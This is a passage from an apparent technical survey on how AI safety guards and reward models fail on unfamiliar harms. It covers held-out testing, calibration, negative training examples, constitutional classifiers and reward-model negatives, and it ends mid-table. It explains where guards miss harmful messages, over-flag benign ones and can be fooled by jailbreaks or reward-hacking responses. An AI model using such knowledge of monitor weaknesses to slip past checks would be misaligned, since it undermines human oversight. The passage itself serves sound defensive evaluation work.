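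of the whole test set. For Qwen3Guard on the held-out sources, $A$ was 0.815 and $F$ was 0.369, which gives 5.4%. A ShieldGemma model with the same training caught harmful messages amounting to 15.4% of the same test set. At least that many messages were therefore harmful, so Qwen3Guard caught at most 35% of them. On familiar sources it had caught at least 84%, even if every one of its errors was a miss. The harmful share did fall between the two tests, from over half to under a quarter, but the guard also became much worse at its job. Llama Guard 3 held up better and caught at least 62% of the harmful messages from the new sources.

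### Learning the source instead of the harm

Six of Fomin's datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only benign ones. All 10,000 Enron emails, for example, are benign. A guard could learn that anything formatted like an Enron email is benign. This rule would make no errors on those emails, either in training or in a random test split, and its training loss on them would be as low as that of a rule that recognizes harm. But it would fail on any harmful message in the same format.

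A language model's internal state contains plenty of information for such a shortcut. Fomin trained a second classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from. It was right 89.1% of the time when it used the raw internal state, as the probe with the AUROC of 0.912 did, and 96.6% of the time when it used features from a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the internal state as a long list of mostly inactive features. Always guessing the largest dataset would have been right about 14% of the time.

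A probe probably uses this information. Fomin found that the 16 directions in the internal state that best identify the dataset accounted for 9.2% of the size of the probe's weights, compared with 0.4% for directions chosen at random. In a probe that used autoencoder features, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features lost at least half their weight when some single dataset was missing from training.

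The evidence that shortcuts cause the gap is weaker, and Fomin makes no claim about the cause. Deleting those 14 features changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points, because other features made up for them. Removing the 16 directions lowered average accuracy on held-out datasets by 1.75 points, but accuracy rose 21.4 points on one dataset and fell 34.4 on another. The signals for source and harm seem to overlap, so a developer can't just remove one and keep the other. Fomin also tried seven standard remedies, and the best raised accuracy by 0.7 points. Even without shortcuts, accuracy could fall on a new dataset because it contains new harms or labels different things as malicious.

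An auditor can still use the source classifier as a quick warning. If it identifies the source easily, a good result on a random split is poor evidence of how the guard will perform on new sources. The auditor also needs to remove duplicates before the test. Fomin found that 10.5% of the data were exact copies across datasets, all of them benign, and such copies make a held-out benign dataset more familiar to the guard than new traffic would be.

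### Holding out a harm

Leaving a dataset out of training doesn't make its harms new to the probe if another dataset contains similar ones. Training on AdvBench helps a probe with HarmBench, and vice versa. When Fomin removed both, the share of harmful requests that the probe caught fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. Removing all the jailbreak datasets together lowered performance by only one point compared with removing them one at a time.

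An overall figure can easily hide a gap of this kind. Suppose a guard catches 95% of known harms and 40% of unknown ones, and 10% of harmful messages are of unknown kinds. Its overall recall is

$$0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.40 = 0.895.$$

A guard that misses 45 of 900 known harmful messages and 60 of 100 unknown ones has an overall recall of 89.5%, only slightly below its 95% recall on the known messages. The unknown messages are a tenth of the total but account for more than half of the misses. If their share grows to 50%, overall recall drops to 67.5% even though the guard hasn't changed. An auditor should report recall separately for known and unknown messages, with enough of each to estimate it reliably.

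Some guards handle harms left out of their training data much better than this. In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, Islam and Surdeanu (2026) built a small guard called LEG on DeBERTa, a pretrained language model. They trained one version on all of WildGuardMix, a public safety dataset, and another without four randomly chosen risk topics. Leaving out these topics changed F1 by no more than 1.3 points for disinformation, violence and fraud, but lowered it from 87.3% to 62.2% for copyright violations. WildGuardMix labels topics only for unsafe prompts, so these scores probably include no false alarms. In that case, an F1 of 62.2% corresponds to a recall of about 45%.

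The three good results may be partly due to related topics that stayed in the training data. For instance, WildGuardMix has a separate topic for misinformation that causes material harm, so the guard had still trained on something close to disinformation. The dataset has no topic that close to copyright. An auditor should therefore remove the most closely related topics along with the harm being tested, or at least note which ones remain.

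LEG's F1 fell more when the whole source changed. The table gives F1 for its largest version, which has 304 million parameters. Scores within a column can be compared fairly because the test messages are the same.

| Training data | AEGIS 2.0 test | WildGuardMix test | ToxicChat test |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS 2.0 | 87.5% | 79.0% | 70.0% |
| WildGuardMix | 81.6% | 87.7% | 61.7% |
| ToxicChat | 78.0% | 67.5% | 78.6% |

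Training on a different source lowered scores by 6 to 20 points. A held-out topic from a familiar dataset still shares that dataset's writing style and annotators, so testing only on held-out topics probably overstates how well a guard handles unfamiliar harms. A more demanding test removes a harm from every training source, then evaluates the guard on examples of that harm from a new source.

Technical vocabulary can make a familiar harm hard to recognize. In *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a test of 2,275 examples from finance, medicine and law in which the harm often depends on such vocabulary. In finance, a "haircut" is a reduction in the value assigned to an asset, so someone asking how to obscure large haircuts is asking how to mislead people. On prompts, the general guard WildGuard had an F1 of 84.4%, Llama Guard 3 had 71.1% and ShieldGemma had 17.3%. The guard they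 trained partly on examples from the three fields, also called ExpGuard, reached 93.3%.

That comparison favors ExpGuard, because nearly the same process produced its specialized training examples and the test. A version of ExpGuard trained without those examples provides a fairer comparison. It scored 85.3% on prompts and 92.0% on responses, against 93.3% and 92.7% for the full version. Training on general safety data thus transferred quite well to the specialized fields, and almost completely for responses, perhaps because a full answer includes details that a short technical request omits. The labels are a weak point because three language models supplied them, and people with professional experience checked only the finance examples.

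A guard may also do better on a new harm if somebody describes it. In *RSafe*, Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason through a written list of banned content before giving a verdict. On WildGuardTest, which they kept out of training, the model's F1 was 77.2%, the same as a Llama Guard model's. Its F1 rose to 82.3% when they gave it the test set's own list of harms.

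This is weak evidence about new harms, since Zheng and colleagues didn't remove any category from the training data, which already covered a wide range of harms. It suggests that a description can partly make up for missing examples. But an operator can't describe a harm that nobody has thought of, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge. An auditor can find out how much a guard relies on the operator's foresight by testing each held-out harm twice, with and without its description in the guard's instructions.

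### Was the harm new to the base model?

LEG, ExpGuard and RSafe were all built on language models pretrained on large amounts of text. DeBERTa's pretraining data very likely included discussions of fraud and violence, so when Islam and Surdeanu left those topics out of LEG's training, they were new to the model only as labeled harms. None of the three papers establishes that a held-out harm was unfamiliar to the base model, so their good results are evidence of transfer from all the text the model was trained on, not just the guard's training data.

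Zheng and colleagues' results give some idea of how much a base model can do without further training. Given only the written instructions, the Qwen model had an F1 of 81.9% on prompts from the Aegis dataset, and their training raised it to 84.9%. Training helped more on responses from BeaverTails, another safety dataset, raising F1 from 71.7% to 83.2%.

An auditor should run the base model on a held-out harm with a short instruction before treating that harm as unknown. If the base model already catches 80% of the examples, the guard's success on them is little reason to expect success on a harm that nobody has written about. Harms that became public after the base model's training cutoff are a better test. The auditor could also use a rule the operator has made up, such as a bank's ban on discussing an unreleased product. But the guard needs a description of the rule, so this tests whether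 it can apply an unfamiliar rule rather than notice an unfamiliar harm. Newer base models are trained on more text, which should improve transfer but also makes it harder to find a harm missing from their training data.

### Misses and false alarms on the same messages

Developers often test guards on different benchmarks, which makes the results hard to compare. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) converted seven benchmarks to one format, using about 200 messages from each, half of them harmful. Six general-purpose language models and four guards then either flagged each message or let it through. Since the benchmarks define harm differently, Hu had two other language models relabel 150 of the messages. Their agreement with the original labels was high overall (kappas of 0.89 and 0.87, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) but lower for messages from Aegis (0.68 and 0.61).

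The general models tended toward opposite errors. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 85% of the benign messages and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo 2 7B flagged 10% and missed 54%. Their accuracies, 54% and 68%, don't show this difference. Results also varied by source, with OLMo missing 16% of the harmful messages from one benchmark and 94% of those from another.

A trivial change to the instructions could switch a model from flagging too little to flagging too much. On a benchmark of moral judgments, OLMo missed 80% of the harmful items and flagged 3% of the benign ones. After Hu swapped the letters that stood for the two options, OLMo missed 2% of the harmful items and flagged 73% of the benign ones. Anyone who uses a general model as a guard should test it with the letters assigned both ways.

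For the comparison with guards, Hu left out the moral judgments, which fall outside what the guards are meant to cover.

| Model | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six general models | 32.9% | 18.2% | 20.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% | 15.5% |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% | 9.2% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% | 17.8% |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% | 7.6% |

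All four guards raised fewer false alarms than the average general model and were better calibrated, but Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma missed many more harmful messages. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so a good part of its miss rate comes from harms outside that policy. A wider policy might fix those misses, but a guard that fails to apply a rule it already has needs better training. The results for WildGuard and Aegis look somewhat better than they should, because each guard's training data overlaps with one of the seven benchmarks.

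Half of Hu's messages are harmful, and in most real traffic the share is far smaller. To compare models at other shares, Hu uses the cost

$$R = (1-\pi)\,\text{FA} + \pi\lambda\,\text{Miss},$$

where $\pi$ is the share of harmful messages, FA the false-alarm rate, Miss the miss rate, and $\lambda$ the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm. Take 100,000 messages, of which 1% are harmful. At the rates in the table, Llama Guard 3 would miss 345 harmful messages and raise about 4,750 false alarms. WildGuard would miss 109 and raise about 12,970. WildGuard is the better choice only if a miss costs at least 35 times as much as a false alarm. For some harms it plausibly does, and for mild insults it probably doesn't.

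### Confidence on new sources

Being better calibrated than a general model means little when the average ECE is 20.5%. In 2024, Liu and colleagues had already found that the calibration of nine guards varied greatly with the source of the messages. The original Llama Guard had an ECE of 9.0% on one set of prompts and 68.1% on HarmBench. Calibration also depended on which chatbot wrote the responses. WildGuard's ECE was 9.2% on responses from a Qwen model and 37.3% on responses from Koala, an older chatbot. A developer who replaces the chatbot should therefore test the guard again, even if the guard and its rules stay the same.

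Liu and colleagues also gave the guards a prompt of a single space, which roughly shows a guard's default verdict. WildGuard assigned it a 99.5% probability of being safe and Llama Guard 3 assigned 90.5%, but a stricter Aegis model assigned only 29.4%. "Safe" is the right answer for a blank message, but a guard that defaults to it risks letting unfamiliar harms through.

In another test, the guards judged a blank response to a real prompt. Llama Guard 3 gave the blank response an average 63% probability of being safe when the prompt was safe, and 16% when the prompt was unsafe. It seems to have been judging the prompt. A test of a response guard should therefore pair harmful responses with harmless prompts, and harmless responses with harmful prompts.

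Temperature scaling divides all the logits by a constant $T$, which changes the probability of the guard's chosen label to $\sigma(\text{gap}/T)$. With $T = 5$, the guard's probability that the forged polling notice is safe would fall from 0.993 to 0.73. Hu fitted a temperature for each of the six general models and got values between 2.7 and 9.0. A value above 1 means that the model was overconfident, so all six were. Scaling cut their calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Gemma 2 9B's error, for example, fell from 16.9% to 3.7%.

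Liu and colleagues had much less success with guards. They fitted each temperature on XSTest, a small benchmark of prompts, and applied it to the other datasets. For the original Llama Guard, this cut the ECE on XSTest from 20.5% to 9.4%, but the average ECE over seven sets of prompts fell only from 28.5% to 26.3%. WildGuard's average fell only slightly, from 14.4% to 14.0%. For MD-Judge, a guard that checks responses, the average ECE rose from 11.4% to 14.5%.

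The split is the most likely reason for the difference. Hu fitted each temperature on a random half of the pooled messages and tested it on the other half, which came from the same seven benchmarks. The comparison is imperfect because the two papers tested different models, but the difference resembles what Fomin found for accuracy. An auditor should fit the temperature on some sources and measure the ECE on others.

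Temperature scaling doesn't change which messages a guard is most confident about, so it can't improve the choice of messages for human review. Hu tested that choice separately by sending the least confident half of the messages to review and measuring the error rate on the rest.

| Model | Error rate on all messages | Error rate on the most confident half |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 13.6% | 4.4% |
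| Gemma 2 9B | 17.3% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.5% | 8.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 25.5% | 12.0% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 32.2% | 24.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.4% | 33.2% |

Sending a random half to review would leave the error rate unchanged on average, so confidence was useful for every model, though by very different amounts. Qwen2.5 32B and OLMo had almost the same ECE before scaling, but review cut the error rate by about two thirds for Qwen2.5 32B and by less than a quarter for OLMo, so a low ECE doesn't guarantee that review will work.

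Hu reports each guard's error rate averaged over every possible share of messages sent to review. The average was 6.9% for WildGuard and 17.4% for ShieldGemma. Without any review, ShieldGemma's error rate was 27%, so it must have been confident about many of its mistakes.

These figures pool all the benchmarks, so a guard could do worse than the average on an unfamiliar harm. An auditor should repeat the calculation for each held-out harm. Suppose a guard misses 60 of 100 messages about a new harm, and human review covers half of all traffic but only 10 of those misses. The other 50 would still get through.

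## Choosing the negative examples to train on

If a guard misses most messages about a new harm, its developer can add examples of that harm to the training data. Preparing for a harm nobody has thought of is harder. Researchers mostly try to do this with negative examples, which teach a scorer what not to accept, flag or reward. For an image classifier, negatives are pictures that belong to none of its classes. For a guard, they can be benign messages it should not flag or harmful messages it should not pass. For a reward model, they are responses that should get a low score.

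The toy guard with a single feature illustrates how negatives can reduce open space risk. With benign training messages at 20 to 30 and harmful ones at 50 to 60, it classified everything below 40 as safe, which gave it an open space risk of 0.75. Adding harmful messages between 80 and 90 would change nothing, because the guard already flags that region. Harmful messages between 0 and 5 would help a little. If the guard puts each boundary halfway between the nearest benign and harmful examples, its safe region shrinks to 12.5 to 40, and the risk falls to 17.5/27.5, or 0.64. Harmful messages at 10 to 15 and at 35 to 40 would reduce the risk to 5/15, or 0.33.

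Negative examples protect against unforeseen inputs when they lie close to the known examples and on every side of them. This is possible with a single feature, which has only two sides, but a language model represents text in thousands of dimensions, and no dataset surrounds the known examples in all of them.

### Training a classifier on "none of these"

The oldest method adds a background class, an extra output for everything that isn't a known class. The loss on a negative example is $-\log S_{\text{bg}}(x)$, where $S_{\text{bg}}$ is the network's probability for the background class. This trains the network to put letters, photographs and everything else unknown into one region of its internal representation, although they may have nothing in common.

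Dhamija and colleagues proposed two losses that need no extra class. Their entropic open-set loss asks the network to give every known class the same probability when the input is a negative. With $C$ known classes, and $S_c(x)$ for the probability of class $c$, it is

$$J_E(x) = \begin{cases} -\log S_c(x) & \text{if } x \text{ belongs to known class } c,\\[4pt] -\dfrac{1}{C}\displaystyle\sum_{c=1}^{C}\log S_c(x) & \text{if } x \text{ is a negative.}\end{cases}$$

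Suppose a network recognizes the ten digits and the negative is a letter. The loss is lowest, at $\log 10 \approx 2.30$, when every digit gets a probability of 0.1. If the network gives 0.91 to one digit and 0.01 to each of the others, the loss is 4.15. A threshold on the highest probability can then reject inputs for which no digit has a high probability.

The Objectosphere loss adds a condition on the length of $F(x)$, the internal vector from which the network computes its logits:

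$$J_R(x) = J_E(x) + \lambda \begin{cases} \max(\xi - \|F(x)\|,\,0)^2 & \text{if } x \text{ belongs to a known class},\\[4pt] \|F(x)\|^2 & \text{if } x \text{ is a negative.}\end{cases}$$

The Objectosphere loss pulls the vectors of negatives toward zero and pushes those of known inputs to a length of at least $\xi$. At zero length all the logits are equal, provided the last layer adds no constants. Unknown inputs tend to have shorter vectors even after ordinary training, and the loss increases the difference. The digit network's vectors had an average length of 95 for digits and 32 for Devanagari characters after ordinary training, compared with 77 and 2 after training with the Objectosphere loss.

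Dhamija and colleagues compared the methods by setting each threshold so that the network mistook only 1% of unknown images for a known class, then measuring the share of known images it still classified correctly. The digit network used Latin letters as negatives. A second network, which recognized ten classes of photographed objects, used half of the object groups from another photo collection.

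| Network and unknown images | No negatives | Background class | Entropic open-set | Objectosphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, tested on Devanagari | 7.8% | 75.3% | 95.8% | 96.6% |
| Photos, tested on the other half of the groups | 23.4% | 34.3% | 35.0% | 36.0% |
| Photos, tested on house numbers | 46.0% | 48.0% | 42.8% | 50.7% |

Letters were excellent negatives for Devanagari characters, which are also made of pen strokes. The photo network gained much less, and on house numbers the entropic loss did worse than training without negatives. The choice of negatives also mattered in the digit experiments, where training on letters protected the network against photographs, but training on photographs did not protect it against letters. This matches the toy guard, where only negatives near the benign messages moved the boundary much.

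The entropic loss would work unchanged in a language model, but the Objectosphere loss would not, because the normalization layer before the output head largely fixes the length of the feature vectors, which this loss is meant to shrink. A developer could apply the penalty before that layer, but the layer would then remove the difference in length, so a separate detector would have to measure it before normalization.

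### Outlier Exposure

A developer who can't predict what will turn up might simply use a large and varied collection of other data. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, tested this idea on images and text. For a classifier with output probabilities $f_c$, they minimize

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{known}}\bigl[-\log f_y(x)\bigr] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\Bigl[-\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\log f_c(x')\Bigr],$$

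where $y$ is the correct class of a known example $x$, and $x'$ comes from the outlier collection. The penalty on outliers is the same as in the entropic open-set loss, with a weight $\lambda$ that was 0.5 for images and 1 for text. The test data came from different datasets than the outliers, and Hendrycks and colleagues did not tune the method to them.

For text, the researchers trained small recurrent networks, an older design than today's language models, and used sentences from Wikipedia as outliers. Training on these outliers raised the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar text from 82.7% to 97.7% for a classifier of newsgroup topics, from 82.1% to 99.3% for a classifier of question types, and from 61.6% to 89.3% for a classifier that labels movie reviews positive or negative. The movie review classifier is the most like a safety classifier, because it has only two classes, and it was still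 the weakest of the three. When set to catch 90% of unfamiliar texts, it wrongly flagged 27% of ordinary reviews, down from 75%.

A guard with only two classes, trained this way, would give unfamiliar text a 0.5 probability of being safe, but it should also give about 0.5 to a familiar message that is ambiguous. A developer who wants to treat the two cases differently needs a third output or a separate detector. However, Hendrycks and colleagues found that classifiers with an extra reject class detected outliers less well than ordinary multiclass classifiers, even with Outlier Exposure.

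The variety of outliers mattered more than their quantity. One experiment used other image classes as outliers for a ten-class image classifier and measured the area under the precision-recall curve, a detection score that accounts for how rare outliers are. The score was 78.5% with 10 outlier classes, 85.1% with 30 and 85.3% with 50. By contrast, using only 50,000 images from a collection of 80 million barely reduced performance.

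Outliers used for training shouldn't be too easy to spot. When Hendrycks and colleagues made outliers by adding noise to known images, the network learned to recognize that noise and got no better at detecting anything else. When they used unprocessed Wikipedia text as outliers, the classifier could tell it from the training data by superficial cues, and cleaning the text to resemble that data helped significantly. But giving more weight to difficult outliers made the detector slightly worse at catching plain noise, so a developer needs some easy negatives too.

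*Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) reports that the method falls short when the normal data are very diverse or the anomalies are subtle. For example, random photographs were not very informative for finding defects in manufactured products. Both conditions apply to safety classifiers, because benign messages cover nearly every subject and a forged polling notice may differ from a real one by a single address.

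### Having a language model write the unfamiliar text

Real outliers near a safety classifier's boundary are hard to collect, but a language model can write them. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 70B write text that differed from a classifier's training data. They then retrained Llama 2 13B with two labels for the original task and a third, serving as a background class, for unfamiliar text.

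One classifier judged whether online comments were toxic. Another judged whether a chatbot's response was harmful, and the only harm in its training data was nonviolent unethical behavior. The table shows the share of unfamiliar texts that each detector accepted as familiar when it accepted 95% of familiar texts, so lower is better. The existing-scores column shows the best of four detectors that use no negative examples.

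| Task | Unfamiliar text | Existing scores | Synthetic negatives | Real negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Math problems | 96.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Toxicity | Code problems | 80.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Toxicity | Movie reviews | 61.9% | 10.2% | 0.1% |
| Toxicity | Implicit hate speech | 83.8% | 12.7% | 4.8% |
| Harm | Math problems | 24.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Harm | Code problems | 34.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
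| Harm | Sexual content, drugs and weapons | 89.7% | 55.8% | 22.0% |
| Harm | Discrimination and hate speech | 91.7% | 66.4% | 50.6% |

Synthetic negatives worked perfectly for math and code, which are easy to tell apart from toxic comments, but much worse for new categories of harm. Even a detector trained on real examples of discrimination and hate speech accepted half of such content as familiar, so part of the difficulty is that the categories overlap. Training on synthetic negatives that imitated the other new categories (sexual content, drugs and weapons) also reduced the classifier's accuracy on its own kind of harm to 68.9%, compared with 83.5% for one trained without negatives.

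These tests are easier than real use in one way, because Abbas and colleagues generated a separate set of negatives for each kind of unfamiliar text. A developer facing an unforeseen harm would not know which negatives to generate. They also tested some transfer between kinds. A toxicity detector trained on synthetic hate speech and math problems accepted no code problems, although it had not been trained on any. But adding math and code did little for nearby text. On implicit hate speech, the detector trained with synthetic hate speech alone had an error 7.9 points higher than one trained on real data. Adding the math and code sets reduced that gap only to 7.1 points.

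Abbas and colleagues also used synthetic negatives with the Starling reward model, which ranked 98% of chat pairs correctly on RewardBench but only 58% of reasoning pairs. They left the reward model unchanged and trained one extra layer on its internal state to tell chat from reasoning. The layer was right 94.8% of the time when trained on synthetic data and 95.2% when trained on real data. A developer could use its output to ignore rewards on reasoning prompts. But the experiment targeted a weakness already known from the benchmark, so it gives no evidence that the layer would recognize an unfamiliar subject.

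### Gaps that cause false alarms and gaps that cause misses

A guard needs training examples of ordinary benign text from every setting where it will operate. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an open guard for user prompts. To make it recognize harmful requests in many languages, the developers included translated harmful prompts in an early version's training data, but no translated benign ones. That version flagged the Chinese sentence for "the weather is nice today" as harmful with near certainty, because Chinese script had appeared only in harmful training examples.

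Training on benign text that looks harmful prevents false alarms on messages that come closer to breaking the rules. If every training message with the word "accelerant" is about committing arson, a safety classifier can reach a low training loss by flagging the word. It will then also flag a fire investigator's question about how to detect accelerants in debris.

Gaps in the harmful training examples cause a classifier to miss harmful text, as with the forged polling notice. This also happens when a familiar harm appears in an unfamiliar language. Before its developers added translations to the training data, HaloGuard missed translated harmful prompts at a much higher rate than English ones.

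Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other, which makes the cause harder to see. Suppose a guard scores both arson requests and fire investigators' questions at 0.9. After the investigators complain, the operator raises the threshold to 0.95. The false alarms stop, but the guard now misses the arson requests, even though its training data contained plenty of them. Training on more benign lookalikes would fix this, but adding more arson requests probably wouldn't.

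### Training data from written rules

An Anthropic experiment shows this exchange. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to block help with chemical weapons. They started with a constitution, here a written list of allowed and disallowed content. Disallowed content included obtaining and purifying restricted chemicals, while allowed content included high-school chemistry and common medicines.

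A language model without safety training wrote prompts for every category on the list, along with harmful and harmless responses. Another model removed accidental refusals. The developers then created more examples by translating the existing ones, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks. They also added a fixed pool of ordinary benign text.

Sharma and colleagues trained guards with and without the examples written from the allowed list, keeping the ordinary benign pool in both cases. Including those examples improved jailbreak detection by more than 40% at the same false-alarm limit. As in the arson example, the likely reason is that without benign lookalikes, harmless text gets high scores and the developers have to raise the threshold. Removing only the harmless chemistry, only the harmless text on other subjects, or only the harmful text on other subjects also made the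 guards worse. Harmful text on other subjects, such as instructions for a Ponzi scheme, counts as a negative here because the guards' rules covered only chemical weapons.

With all the data, the chatbot and its guards blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the chatbot alone. The attempts included 5,681 that used techniques missing from the training data. However, all of them sought answers to the same ten questions about chemical weapons, so the test covered new wordings of a familiar harm but no new harms.

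False alarms were rare overall but more common on questions close to the subjects the rules cover. On 5,000 conversations from Claude's users, the guards raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. Of 1,000 conversations about chemistry, they blocked 3.4% that the chatbot would otherwise have answered. They flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam for language models, and 26% of those in GPQA, which contains very difficult science questions. Larger guards raised fewer false alarms at the same detection rate, so training on more lookalikes may not be the only way to reduce the GPQA figure.

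Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a later version refused only 0.05% of production traffic. That system also evaluated responses together with their prompts and combined several classifiers, so better training data can't be the only reason for the low refusal rate.

Sharma and colleagues used a language model to invent attacks and collected those that produced harmful output. Many of the responses did not answer the question the attack was meant to get answered, and training on them lowered the guards' performance. In preliminary experiments for the chemical-weapons guards, the benign prompts that accompanied these attacks were also too similar to the disallowed categories, which made the labels noisier. Correct labels matter most for negatives close to the boundary, because these examples are the most useful but also do the most damage when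 mislabeled.

### Matched pairs and languages

*HaloGuard 1.0* applies the same approach to a much wider set of harms. Its constitution has 2,940 subcategories, and its 1.26 million prompts are 35% harmful, 48% benign lookalikes and 17% ordinary benign text. For every harmful subcategory, the developers wrote a benign counterpart with the same topic and vocabulary but a legitimate purpose, such as journalism, law or history. They used role-play and other jailbreak styles for both harmful and benign prompts, so that the style did not indicate the label. They also kept each pair in the same data split, because a test prompt would be too similar to the training data if its counterpart were in the training set.

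The smaller of its two guards has 0.8 billion parameters. Averaged over seven benchmarks, it caught 90.5% of harmful prompts and had a false-alarm rate of 4.3%. Its average F1 was 90.9%, compared with 87.0% for the best competing open guard, which has about nine times as many parameters. The comparison probably overstates its advantage, because the developers modeled their own training prompts on training prompts from the sources of four of the seven benchmarks. The figures are also for the whole recipe, so they don't show how much the matched pairs contributed.

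After the problem with the Chinese sentence, the developers translated both harmful and benign prompts into 46 languages. The results for the smaller guard on multilingual prompts were uneven:

| Language group | Harmful share of its training data | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 45.4% | 22.1% | 0.3% |
| European languages and Hebrew | 26.7% | 16.2% | 1.0% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 25.4% | 22.5% | 1.4% |
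| Arabic, Persian and Urdu | 27.7% | 22.9% | 2.0% |
| Indian languages and Nepali | 28.7% | 68.5% | 5.8% |
| Southeast Asian languages | 30.1% | 62.7% | 8.7% |

Even in English, the false-alarm rate was five times the 4.3% average from the seven benchmarks, another sign that the rate depends heavily on the source of the test prompts. In the last two groups, the guard flagged about two thirds of benign prompts.

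*HaloGuard 1.0* attributes this to thin coverage, particularly a low share of harmful examples. That explanation doesn't fit the table well. Three groups had even lower harmful shares but far fewer false alarms, and a shortage of harmful examples should cause misses rather than false alarms. The amount of data doesn't explain it either, because the average language in each of the five translated groups supplied between 1.3% and 1.7% of the data. Poor translations or a base model that is weaker in these languages are more plausible causes. Whatever the cause, the developers could not have found the problem by counting training examples.

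### Negatives for reward models

Preference data usually contain two plausible answers to the same prompt. Annotators might compare a good explanation of why the sky is blue with a slightly wrong one, but they rarely see a recipe, an empty response or half a sentence. The training loss therefore does little to constrain how a reward model scores such responses. Three recent methods add negatives to stop reward models from giving high scores to text that doesn't answer the prompt.

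The easiest source of negatives is the rest of the dataset. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, pair each response with one taken from another prompt and label the response that belongs to the prompt as better. For the sky question, the explanation about scattering would be labeled better than a long, well-formatted answer about income tax. The tax answer may have won its own comparison partly because of its length and formatting. In the new pair it loses with the same length and formatting, so those features become less useful for predicting the label.

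They also pair two borrowed responses and label the result a tie. For a gap $d$ between the two scores, a tie has the loss

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(d) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-d),$$

which is lowest at $d = 0$, where it equals $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. At $d = 3$ it is 1.55. This is the entropic open-set loss with two classes, applied to a preference: when neither response has anything to do with the prompt, the reward model should have no opinion. The added pairs raised a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench from about 81% to 84%.

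Responses borrowed from other prompts are fluent and complete, so a reward model may learn to reject them just by checking whether they match the prompt's topic. Training on them would then do little to lower the score of a page of headings on the right topic. Random negatives are also unlikely to include the rare responses that a reward model overscores most. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) searches for those directly, using reinforcement learning to train a language model to write responses that are poor and unlike the training data but still get high rewards. Adding these responses to the reward model's training data as negatives and retraining it made later RLHF more stable. The search takes far more compute than shuffling a dataset, and it covers only the weaknesses it finds.

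Broken responses are easier to produce. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) worked with reward models that decide whether an answer matches a reference solution. They cut off about 20,000 answers after the opening sentence, labeled them wrong and added them to the training data. The retrained model almost never accepted empty openings of this kind. This is good evidence that the method works for a known type of broken answer, but weaker evidence that it works for other types.

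Easy negatives soon have little effect on a reward model's weights. Once the model scores a good answer 5 points above a truncated one, for example, the loss on that pair is only 0.007. To improve the model further, a developer has to find negatives that it still gets wrong.

### A coverage table, and when to stop adding

Training data often lacks particular combinations of attributes, as with the Chinese weather sentence. A developer may have plenty of benign text and plenty of Chinese text but no benign Chinese text. A table with one row per combination makes such gaps visible. The first two rows below are invented examples.

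| Category | Language | Format | Length | Source | Examples to flag or score low | Examples to pass or score high | Error on held-out examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elections | English | Official notice | 100–300 words | Public websites | 0 | 420 | |
| Fire and arson | Chinese | Chat message | Under 50 words | Translation | 900 | 0 | |
| | | | | | | | |
| | | | | | | | |

Given the zeros in the elections and arson rows, a guard is likely to miss harmful text about elections and raise false alarms on harmless text about arson. For a reward model, the same columns count rejected and chosen responses, and rows for empty, truncated and off-topic responses are worth adding. With 15 categories, 20 languages, 5 formats, 3 lengths and 5 sources, the full table would have 22,500 rows. A developer can start with two columns at a time, such as the 300 combinations of category and language,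 and add detail where the guard or reward model will be used most. The last column has to come from real measurements rather than from the example counts, because HaloGuard's weakest languages had about as many training examples as its stronger ones.

To decide whether another set of negatives is worthwhile, the developer should keep several kinds of unfamiliar text out of training, as an auditor holds out a harm. After adding each set, the developer retrains the scorer and measures its errors on these held-out kinds and on familiar data. In the experiment by Hendrycks and colleagues, going from 10 to 30 outlier classes gained 6.6 points, and going from 30 to 50 gained 0.2. Even with 1,000 held-out texts, a 0.2-point change in the error rate would be hard to distinguish from chance.

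When adding negatives stops improving a detector, that result applies only to the kind of negative added and the kind of text tested. The toxicity detector of Abbas and colleagues could not improve further on math and code, but it still accepted one in eight examples of implicit hate speech. The developer should therefore draw the next set of negatives from the held-out kind with the highest error, and hold out a new kind in its place. If errors on new kinds stay high after several rounds, more negatives are unlikely to solve the problem, and the developer needs a detector that doesn't depend on them, such as one trained only on safe text.

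## Adding a detector for unfamiliar inputs

A developer can pair a guard with a second component, a detector that checks whether a message resembles the training data. The system can then flag messages that look harmful or unfamiliar. Most such detectors need no examples of unfamiliar text, so a developer can use them when no one knows which negative examples to write.

### Five detectors and what they need

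In each formula below, a higher score means that the input $x$ is less familiar.

| Detector | Score | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | $-\max_c\, p_c$ | The guard's output probabilities |
| Energy | $-\log \sum_c e^{z_c}$ | The guard's logits |
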